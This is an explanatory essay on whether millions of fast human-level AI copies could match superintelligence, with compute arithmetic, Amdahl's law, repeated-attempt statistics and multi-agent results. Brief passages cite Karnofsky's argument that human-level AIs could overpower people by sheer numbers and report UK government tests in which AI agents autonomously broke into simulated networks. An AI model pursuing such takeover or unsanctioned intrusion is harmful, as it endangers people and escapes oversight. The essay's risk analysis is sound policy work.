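# Many Copies of Human-Level AI or Superintelligence as the Source of Transformative Gains

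## What separates many fast copies of human-level AI from superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform economies and science by two routes, which forecasts often fail to distinguish. Companies could run very large numbers of AI systems that are each about as able as a person, but cheaper and faster. Or developers could build systems more able than any person, which could solve problems that people cannot. Both routes use the same chips and similar methods, and a single company may well pursue both. Some proposals would ban or delay AI above the human level and try to keep most of the benefits of AI below it. How much benefit such a rule would sacrifice, and how much safety it would add, depends on how far large numbers of human-level systems could achieve what people expect of superintelligence.

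### How one trained model becomes many workers

Most of today's leading AI systems are large language models. Such a model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a relatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks, such as solving a math problem or fixing a program. Training can take months on a large cluster of chips, but the developer has to do it only once for each model.

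Training an AI model produces a file of weights, which anyone with the file and enough chips can load and run many times. Each running instance is a copy. All copies of a model have the same weights, and therefore the same skills and blind spots, but each works on its own input, so one can check a contract while another writes code. Inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models, determines how many copies can work at once. The owner can also use it to make each copy faster, or to let a copy work longer on a hard problem, which often gives a better answer. The number of copies and their ability are therefore not quite independent, since the same chips can be used to increase either.

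A human engineer takes two decades or more to raise and educate, and nobody can copy the engineer afterwards. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, points out that the owner of a digital system can copy its memory state as well as its program. The owner could make a thousand copies of an AI that had spent a week on one company's accounts, each with the memory of that week, and could halt and restart them as demand changed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the computers used to train a model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. If that is right, the developer of a human-level AI would have a whole workforce almost as soon as training ended.

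### Speed, number and quality

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of how an intellect can exceed the human one. He used "superintelligence" for any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields, and distinguished three forms of it.

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several factors of ten. Bostrom's example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. Running at ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The rest of the world would not speed up with it. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage in which a friend drops a teacup and the fast mind watches it sink toward the carpet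 for what feels like hours.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and academic fields are modest versions. Bostrom imagined a planet called MegaEarth, with our communication technology but a million times our population. If a scientist of Einstein's caliber appears at least once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and its science would advance very quickly even though no inhabitant was cleverer than people on Earth. Bostrom did not think that increasing the world's population by half would come close to creating a collective superintelligence.

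A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. This form is the hardest to picture because nobody has encountered an example. Bostrom suggests that it would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. An elephant's brain may well have more raw computing power than a human's, but elephants still couldn't do algebra if they thought faster or worked in larger groups. Bostrom also points to people who cannot recognize a simple tune but are otherwise normal. All humans may similarly lack other talents without anyone noticing.

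*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The guide also distinguishes speed from number, a difference that the phrase "many fast copies" tends to hide. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra workers help when a job splits into parts that they can do at the same time, though they have to spend effort keeping each other informed. They don't speed up a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the last. That depends on serial speed, meaning how fast a single copy works through such a chain compared with a person. A human group has the advantage over a single fast mind of more varied knowledge and approaches,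 but it is unclear how much of that variety a group of identical copies would have.

Although the three forms are good at different tasks, Bostrom argued that each could in time develop the technology to create the others. A large, fast population of human-level researchers could do AI research, so any limit on the copies' abilities would also have to apply to the systems they build. Bostrom also thought that a collective could integrate so tightly that it became a single mind of higher quality, so the boundary between the forms is not sharp.

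In Bostrom's broad sense, a sufficiently large population of fast human-level copies already is a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues take a similar view. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. They allow a collective of millions of instances to count as one such system, and they list the coordination of many human-level AIs among four possible pathways to superintelligence. Such a definition is reasonable for judging how powerful AI will become, but it cannot distinguish gains that come from number and speed from gains that need a better mind.

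A narrower term, *qualitative superintelligence*, better distinguishes superintelligence from many fast copies of human-level AI. It means AI that can do intellectual work that no person or group of people could do in practice, however long they had, so speed and number of copies alone don't qualify a system. For example, Genewein and colleagues mention that AI was used in 2026 to translate Bun, a 500,000-line software project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. This was an impressive feat of speed and number, but a team of programmers could have done it given more time. Harder cases will be disputable, because nobody can test whether the world's mathematicians would have found a given proof with another three centuries of work.

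### Which human does "human-level" mean?

"Human-level AI" needs as careful a definition as "superintelligence." METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, quotes the 2018 charter of the AI company OpenAI, which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work." *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean a system at roughly the human median on most cognitive tasks. These standards are so different that a million copies of a system meeting one would be worth far more than a million copies of a system meeting another.

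In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separate depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers). *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the thresholds on their depth scale. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th. A further level begins at the 99th percentile, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

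The meaning of such percentiles depends on who is in the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so the median for surgery is the median surgeon. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, tested on ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system at the 99th percentile of that sample in all ten would match almost anyone in it. But millions of people worldwide would still be better at any one of the ten, presumably including most leading specialists in a demanding field. Burnell and colleagues also warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

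Breadth also complicates the distinction, because no one is a leading chemist, litigator and novelist at once. An AI that equaled the best person in every field would therefore be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, without surpassing the best specialist in any field. Genewein and colleagues concede that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, lying between their two main categories. But it still falls within the human range if the test is what a group of people could do in practice, because a large enough committee of specialists could match it. It is best called *top-expert-level AI* and treated as the upper edge of human-level AI, which extends down to the ordinary competent worker. Present systems are hard to place on this scale because they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

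### A country of geniuses under a capability ceiling

The best-known picture of what AI might soon do combines all of these features. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owner can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together, and some can be specially trained for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter."

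The millions of copies make this a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and their working pace adds considerable speed. They are also described as smarter than Nobel laureates, which is a modest gain in quality of intelligence, far smaller than the advantage people have over chimpanzees.

Suppose governments imposed a *capability ceiling*, a limit on how able AI systems may be, regardless of their number. A ceiling at the level of top experts would take away only the margin by which the inhabitants of Amodei's country of geniuses exceed the best humans. They would keep their numbers, their speed, and their ability to work unsupervised and cooperate, and they would still be geniuses in the ordinary sense of the word. A ceiling at the level of the median worker would leave a country of tireless, very quick office staff, which would be less useful for science. In his January 2026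 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a stronger version of the country, with 50 million people "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, and a ceiling would take more away from that version.

Anyone drafting such a rule would have to decide whether speed counts as ability. Burnell and colleagues keep response speed separate from their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, but any test with a deadline would still partly measure it. The drafters would also have to decide what to test. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a whole system with its built-in tools, and note that modern systems may be able to call on other AI systems. If the ceiling applied only to each copy, a well-organized group of copies could exceed it, while a ceiling on the group would in effect also limit the number of copies. *AI 2040*, a scenario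 that the research group AI Futures Project published as a recommendation, works through one version of the rule. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, development in the scenario pauses at AI that outperforms top experts, while the AI population keeps doubling once or twice a year.

Existing forecasts do not separate the effects of having more AI copies from the effects of having more capable ones, so they seldom show how much of the expected gain would remain, or whether the danger would go away, if a rule capped ability but not number. Amodei's case for faster progress in biology is typical. Amodei thinks that breakthroughs such as the gene-editing method CRISPR could come at ten or more times the present rate "if there were a lot more talented, creative researchers," which is an argument about number. Shortly afterwards Amodei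 writes that hundreds of discoveries are waiting "if scientists were smarter," which is an argument about quality. Amodei's worries about the country of geniuses are just as mixed, and include hostile aims, help for terrorists, a seizure of power by whoever controls the country, and mass unemployment. Mass unemployment requires no ability beyond the human range, only copies that do ordinary work more cheaply, whereas for military domination a margin over the best human strategists and weapons designers might matter a great deal.

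Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports on a US bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, but a national ban does not bind rival states. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* finds a US–Chinese "arms control deal" at the core of the AI Futures Project's plan. How much each side gives up by signing such a pact depends on where the gains from AI lie. If most of them lie below the pact's capability ceiling, a government that keeps its word loses little and has less reason to cheat. If most lie above it, each side would give up a great deal, and if millions of human-level copies are themselves dangerous, the pact would protect each side too little.

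## How many copies could be run, and how fast?

If AI capability reached a ceiling, the number of copies would still depend mostly on how many chips exist and how much computing a copy needs to do the work a person does in an hour. Both are changing quickly, and published estimates range from hundreds of thousands of copies to nearly two billion.

### The basic arithmetic

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model needs a roughly fixed number of arithmetic operations to produce each token. Dividing the available computing power by that number gives the tokens that all copies together can write in a second, and dividing again by the pace of one copy gives the number of copies:

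copies = usable inference compute ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a company has a million chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the company gets 30% of that in practice, or a total of 3 × 10^20 operations a second. A model performs about two operations per token for each weight it uses, so one that uses 100 billion weights needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. The chips can then generate 1.5 billion tokens a second. If a person thinks at 10 tokens a second, that is enough for 150 million copies at human pace, or 1.5 million copies at 100 times human pace.

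The best current chips can generate more than the 1,500 tokens a second that the example assumes. AMD's MI455X generated 21,333 tokens a second running DeepSeek-R1 in a November 2026 test, according to company figures reported in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* (Hart, 2026). DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion weights per token, which accounts for a factor of nearly three, and the rest of the difference comes from the faster chip. A million MI455Xs could in principle run 2 billion copies of DeepSeek-R1 at 10 tokens a second. But DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025 and is far behind today's best models. The test was also "offline", meaning that the chip received all the requests at the start and could process them in the most efficient order because no user was waiting.

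### How many tokens does an hour of work take?

The human pace of 10 tokens a second is the least certain number in the example. People speak at about 150 words a minute, which is three or four tokens a second. They may think faster than they speak, but nobody can count the tokens in a thought. In practice, the comparison depends on how many tokens a copy needs to do the work a person does in an hour.

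A hard task can take many tokens. A modern model writes long reasoning that the user never sees, tries approaches that fail, and checks its own results. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, uses about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to usage data cited in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026).

A copy running at 10 tokens a second produces 288,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If it needs about 3 million tokens to do a day's work, it has to run at about 100 tokens a second to keep up with one employee. The million chips then supply 15 million workers instead of 150 million.

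The research group Epoch AI used the same idea to count "digital workers," comparing the tokens that OpenAI's models produced each day with the tokens that a human worker can process in a day. *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, by Fighter's World, criticizes this method as static and proposes a model that also accounts for changes in efficiency, hardware and reliability. Reliability matters because a copy that fails half the time needs at least twice as many tokens for each finished job.

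### How many copies fit in memory?

Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* that the capacity to run models depends on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic. Arithmetic is often not the scarcest of these resources. A chip's fastest memory has to hold the model's weights, which all the copies on the chip share, and a separate key-value cache for each copy. The cache keeps intermediate results for everything the copy has read and written so far, so that the chip does not have to recompute them for every new token. It grows as the task goes on.

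Agents depend heavily on this cache. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, compared with 1.4 trillion for people. Most of the agents' input was material they had already read. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) presents a benchmark of coding agents with contexts of up to a million tokens, in which the cache already holds more than 95% of the input. The cache saves a lot of arithmetic, but it occupies memory for as long as the copy is active.

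Suppose each chip in the example has 300 gigabytes of fast memory. The model's 100 billion weights take 100 gigabytes at one byte each. If a copy in the middle of a long task needs 10 gigabytes of cache, the remaining space holds 20 copies. A million chips could therefore hold 20 million active copies, far fewer than the 150 million that computing power alone would allow. An MI455X, with 432 gigabytes, would hold 33 copies.

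Engineers can work around this limit by compressing the cache, or by moving it to slower, cheaper memory while a copy waits for a program to finish. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) gives Nvidia's figures for the change from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin chips. Fast memory per chip rose by only about 3%, while the amount of agents' work per dollar rose by up to 30 times. The 30-fold gain is the manufacturer's maximum, but the number of copies can still grow much faster than the memory on each chip.

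### Why speed and number trade off

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip has to read the weights and the copy's cache from memory. The time this takes limits how fast each copy can run, no matter how many operations per second the chip can perform.

When a chip serves several copies together, it can read the weights once and use them to write a token for every copy, but it still has to read each copy's cache separately. If the chip in the example reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its owner faces these choices:

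| Copies on the chip | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each copy | Speed against a person at 10 tokens a second | Tokens per second, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 GB | 73 | 7.3 times | 73 |
| 5 | 150 GB | 53 | 5.3 times | 267 |
| 20 | 300 GB | 27 | 2.7 times | 533 |

Running one copy instead of 20 makes that copy nearly three times as fast but cuts the chip's total output to about a seventh. An owner would choose 20 slower copies for many separate jobs, but might choose a single fast one for an urgent chain of reasoning.

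Even with 20 copies, the chip produces 533 tokens a second, about a third of the 1,500 its arithmetic capacity would allow. At that rate, a million chips would do the work of 53 million people at human pace. If hard tasks also take ten times as many tokens as the example assumed, the figure falls to about 5 million. Faster memory, smaller caches and models that use only some of their weights for each token would all raise it.

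A copy at 100 times human pace would have to write 1,000 tokens a second. If it ran alone, it would need the memory of about 14 such chips, even if dividing the work added no overhead. Sharing a group of chips helps, because the copies can also share the reading of the weights. But the chips have to exchange results many times for every token, and in a large group these exchanges take up a growing share of the time. The figure of 1.5 million copies at 100 times human pace is therefore optimistic for ordinary chips.

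Better software can increase both the number of copies and their speed. One common method has a small model predict the next several tokens and the large model check them all in one step. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company tuned the software that runs the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 chips. It reports three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and twice the speed per user with over a hundred sessions at once. The chips' owner still has to choose between output per chip and speed per user, so the company plots one against the other for 1 to 1,024 agents.

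A fast copy may also have to wait for the physical world or for other software, as Amodei notes. Suppose a person spends a tenth of their time on a job waiting for tests to run. A copy that thinks 100 times as fast but waits as long for the tests will finish the job only about nine times as fast.

### Why published estimates differ

The best-known early estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky argued that human-level AIs could overpower people by numbers alone, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing needed to train and run an AI that could transform the economy. Training such a system around 2036 would take about 10^30 operations, and running a copy would take about 10^14 operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million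 years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year.

This is only twice the 150 million in the worked example, partly by luck. Karnofsky assumed about 100 times as much computing power as the example does, but also that each copy needs 50 times as much. The result depends on how long training takes, too. If the company had finished the same training in four months, the computers it used could run about 900 million copies at once.

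The other estimates count different chips and assume different speeds. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has a fictional company running 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed in September 2027. That is equivalent to 15 million people working at human speed, and it counts only the company's own AI researchers. Amodei's estimate of millions of copies matches the size of training clusters expected by about 2027. At 10 to 100 times human speed, those copies would be equivalent to tens or hundreds of millions of people.

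The most detailed recent estimate is Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). It is based on the supply of fast memory rather than arithmetic capacity, because memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Li and Bye calculated potential chip production from projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They estimated that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the 1.9 billion figure the upper bound.

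Li and Bye also express their results in full-time employee equivalents. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as an employee on a 40-hour week. Their range of 140 million to 700 million employees for the top models therefore corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents.

| Estimate | Chips counted | Copies at once | Speed | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
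| Cold Takes (2022) | Those that trained one model, around 2036 | 300 million, for a year | Human | 300 million |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | One company's, for its own AI research, 2027 | 300,000 | 50 times human | 15 million |
| Amodei (2026) | Those that trained one model, around 2027 | Millions | 10 to 100 times human | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Li and Bye, top models | All AI chips made in 2025–27 | 33–167 million | Not counted | 140–700 million, by hours alone |
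| Li and Bye, cheap model | All AI chips made in 2025–27 | 1.9 billion | Not counted | 8 billion, by hours alone |

Epoch AI's agents are sessions of existing models, and an hour of an agent's time is not always worth an hour of a person's. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as one that can take a rough request and keep working until the job is finished, and notes that AI tools spend most of their time waiting for the user's next command. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 test of six models, including the leading Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organization's own work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The figure of 167 million agents is therefore an estimate of how many human-level copies the chips could run if each needed about as much computing as today's best models.

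Companies also would not use every chip to run agents for hire, since they need many for training and research. Li and Bye conservatively assume that 20% of computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the top models would supply roughly 7 million to 33 million agents. At current prices, Li and Bye's main estimate implies $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion in yearly revenue, whereas the leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if present growth continues. Li and Bye accept that the result could be a glut of agents. However, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which is evidence against a glut.

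### How fast would numbers grow under a capability ceiling?

These figures apply to one moment, and the cost of running AI at a given level of ability is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

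The cost of a given level of ability falls at different rates in different fields, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. It falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

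Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is also growing, 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. If the share of spending that goes to running models stays the same, and each dollar buys 13 times as many copies at a given level of ability as it did a year earlier, the number of copies grows 39- to 52-fold a year. At 45-fold growth, a million copies would become 45 million after one year and about 2 billion after two.

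Multiplying the 13-fold fall in cost by the growth of the chip stock instead would count some progress twice, because better chips both add to the world's computing capacity and lower the cost of running a model. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the growth of the chip stock at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so this method would give a similar answer, 43-fold growth in copies.

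If AI abilities reached a lasting ceiling, the number of copies would probably grow by less than 40- or 50-fold a year. When a company cuts its profit margin, its customers can afford more copies, but its chips can't run more. If prices fell at the slower rate for abilities that are two years old, the same spending would multiply the number of copies 14- to 19-fold a year. A ceiling might slow the fall in prices further, because developers often improve small models by training them on the output of more capable ones, and a ceiling would limit how capable those larger models could be.

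In the slowest case, nobody improves the models. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year as companies bought more and better chips, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, the number of copies of one unchanged model would still grow almost 100-fold in three years. A memory shortage could slow this growth, but a ceiling on the models' ability would not. In *AI 2040*, the AI population doubles only once or twice a year, but governments there limit compute as well as ability.

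Even if AI ability had a ceiling, some countries could still run more copies than others. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries ran the same model on those chips, the United States would have about seven times as many copies.

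## When can many equal workers replace one better one?

The value of extra workers depends on the job. A country with seven times as many copies of an AI as its rival could answer seven times as many customer complaints, but it might design a jet engine only slightly sooner. If none of its copies could see how to prove a theorem, having more of them might not help at all. For some kinds of job, a simple calculation shows how much extra workers add.

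### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job of fixed size:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/N)

Here N is the number of workers, and f is the share of the work they can divide among themselves. The remaining share, 1 − f, is a serial chain of steps that one worker has to do while the others wait.

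Suppose one person would need 100 weeks to write a large program. Five of those weeks go to settling the design and fitting the finished parts together. Any number of programmers can share the other 95, so f is 0.95. Ten programmers of the same ability would need 14.5 weeks, five for the serial steps and 9.5 for the rest. A hundred would need just under six weeks, and a thousand about 5.1. A million would finish less than a tenth of a week sooner than a thousand. No number of programmers could finish in less than five weeks, so the speed-up never exceeds 20-fold.

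Faster programmers would shorten those five weeks too. If each copy works at ten times human speed, the serial steps take half a week, and a large enough team finishes up to 200 times as fast as one person. But faster copies mean fewer of them: the chip in the earlier example could run one copy at 7.3 times human speed, five at 5.3 times or 20 at 2.7 times. Combining those speeds with Amdahl's law shows how many times faster than one person the chip would finish a job:

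| Share of the job that copies can divide | 1 copy | 5 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.3 | 22 | 27 |
| 50% | 7.3 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 7.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

Twenty slow copies are the best choice for the large program but the worst for a job that is half serial. The owner could do better on the half-serial job by switching between one fast copy for the serial steps and 20 slow ones for the rest, which would finish it about 13 times as fast as a person.

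Extra copies can sometimes speed up even a serial chain by guessing the result of each step before it is known. Suppose each step has three possible results. While one copy works on the first step, three more can start on the second, one for each possible result of the first, and nine can start on the third. Once all have finished, the owner keeps the line of work that guessed correctly and discards the others. The number of lines triples with every step, so a million copies could cover only 13 steps in the time of one. Most steps in research have far more than three possible results, so the gain would be even smaller.

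Amdahl's law applies to one job of fixed size, but a company with a million copies would be unlikely to use them all to write the same program faster. It would write thousands of programs at once, or a much bigger one. Managers can also redesign many jobs so that more of the work runs in parallel. The law therefore doesn't limit the total work that a large population of copies could do. It matters most for urgent jobs and for long chains of discoveries in which each question depends on the previous result.

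### Trying until something works

Many workers can also attempt the same problem separately, and only one of them has to succeed. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of solving it at least once. But if the chance on each attempt is zero, adding copies doesn't help.

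The formula also gives the number of attempts the weaker model needs to match one attempt by a better model. If the better model solves the same problem half the time, the weaker one needs 693 attempts to have the same 50% chance. The better model is therefore cheaper unless each of its attempts costs more than 693 times as much.

Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. For some work, a computer can do this. Tests show whether new code behaves as it should, and a proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. But nobody may know for years whether a business strategy was right.

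Even a fairly good check may not reliably pick out the right answers. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand is right, and that the check passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. A million attempts then produce 1,000 right answers and about 10,000 wrong ones that pass. Only about 9% of the answers that pass are right, and making more attempts doesn't raise that share.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from public software projects, where tests can check each solution. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. It thus beat the best system of the time, a stronger one that solved 43% with a single attempt, although 250 attempts cost 250 times as much as one attempt by the same model.

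If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 20 attempts per problem would have solved 97% of them. But 44% were still unsolved after 250 attempts, so the model must have had a good chance on some problems and almost none on others. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubles. In this test, each doubling added about five percentage points on average. At that pace, solving the rest would take more than 100,000 attempts per problem, and any problems the model had no chance of solving would still be unsolved.

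The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models, has run two tests in which an AI agent had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The Decoder reports that in the easier test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that Mythos Preview was really better. Even if it was, giving GPT-5.5 a second attempt would have made up the difference. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, compared with 30% for Mythos Preview in one.

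The contrast was much sharper on the harder network, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

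This looks like a case in which no number of weaker agents would have been enough, but repeated failures cannot prove that GPT-5.6 Sol had no chance of success. If it had a 5% chance per attempt, it would more likely than not fail 12 times out of 12, but it would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the institute itself thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

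The newest model was also cheaper to use. Constantin reports that the median success cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. Replacing a better model with many runs of a worse one would therefore require the worse one to be very cheap.

No security team was watching the simulated network, so a failed attempt had no consequences. On a real network, one clumsy attempt might alert the defenders and ruin the chances of the next hundred. Repeated attempts help even less in surgery or diplomacy, where a failure can be impossible to undo.

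### Pooling judgment

When no test can pick out the right answer, a group can vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, showed that if people's errors on a yes-or-no question are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than a single voter when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate when each is more likely to be wrong. For example, the majority of a group of 101 people is right about 98% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

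In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. The team played whichever move got the most votes, even if it got less than half of them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

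Most members of the World Team would presumably have lost quickly to Kasparov on their own, so the group played far better than its average member. Chess suits a group fairly well because people can examine different moves at the same time and then compare findings. Still, 50,000 people with plenty of time did not quite replace one better player, though a single game is weak evidence and Kasparov had the small advantage of moving first. The team also had an advantage that equal copies would lack, because its members differed in skill and the weaker ones could follow the advice of the stronger.

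Copies of one model have the same blind spots, which makes their votes less informative. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gets the same 40% wrong. A hundred and one copies would all give the same wrong answers, so a majority vote would also score 60%. In practice, copies don't always agree, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the owner can give each copy different instructions or material to read. But if the model tends toward the wrong answer on a question, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

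Adding a different model can help more than adding copies. If a model cannot solve 30% of some set of problems, no number of its copies will solve more than 70%. If a second model also fails on 30%, but independently of the first, only 9% would be left that neither could solve. A real second model would help less, because developers train models on similar data and they probably fail on many of the same problems.

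Bostrom's MegaEarth also depends on variety. It has so many Einsteins because people differ widely in talent, and a few in every generation are extraordinary. A million copies of one competent physicist might not include a single Einstein. If the capability ceiling were at the level of the median worker, more copies would not supply the rare minds that a larger human population would, though every copy could be that exceptional if the ceiling were at the level of top experts.

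### What teams of agents gain and lose

Members of a team can divide the work and correct each other's mistakes, but communicating takes effort. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form almost 500,000, so in a large team not everyone can talk to everyone else. A coordinator reduces the number of conversations but may become a bottleneck. Fred Brooks warned in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book about software projects, that adding people to a late project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

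Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much AI agents gain and lose by working together. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, using each model as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In the independent teams, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their results. In the other three kinds, the agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the task with one another, or did both.

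The single agent received more rounds of work to make up for its lack of teammates, so that every arrangement had about the same computing budget. In all, the experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The table gives the average share of tasks that the agents completed successfully, rounded to whole percentages:

| Kind of task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
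|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with many software tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Technical tasks on a command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software problems | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

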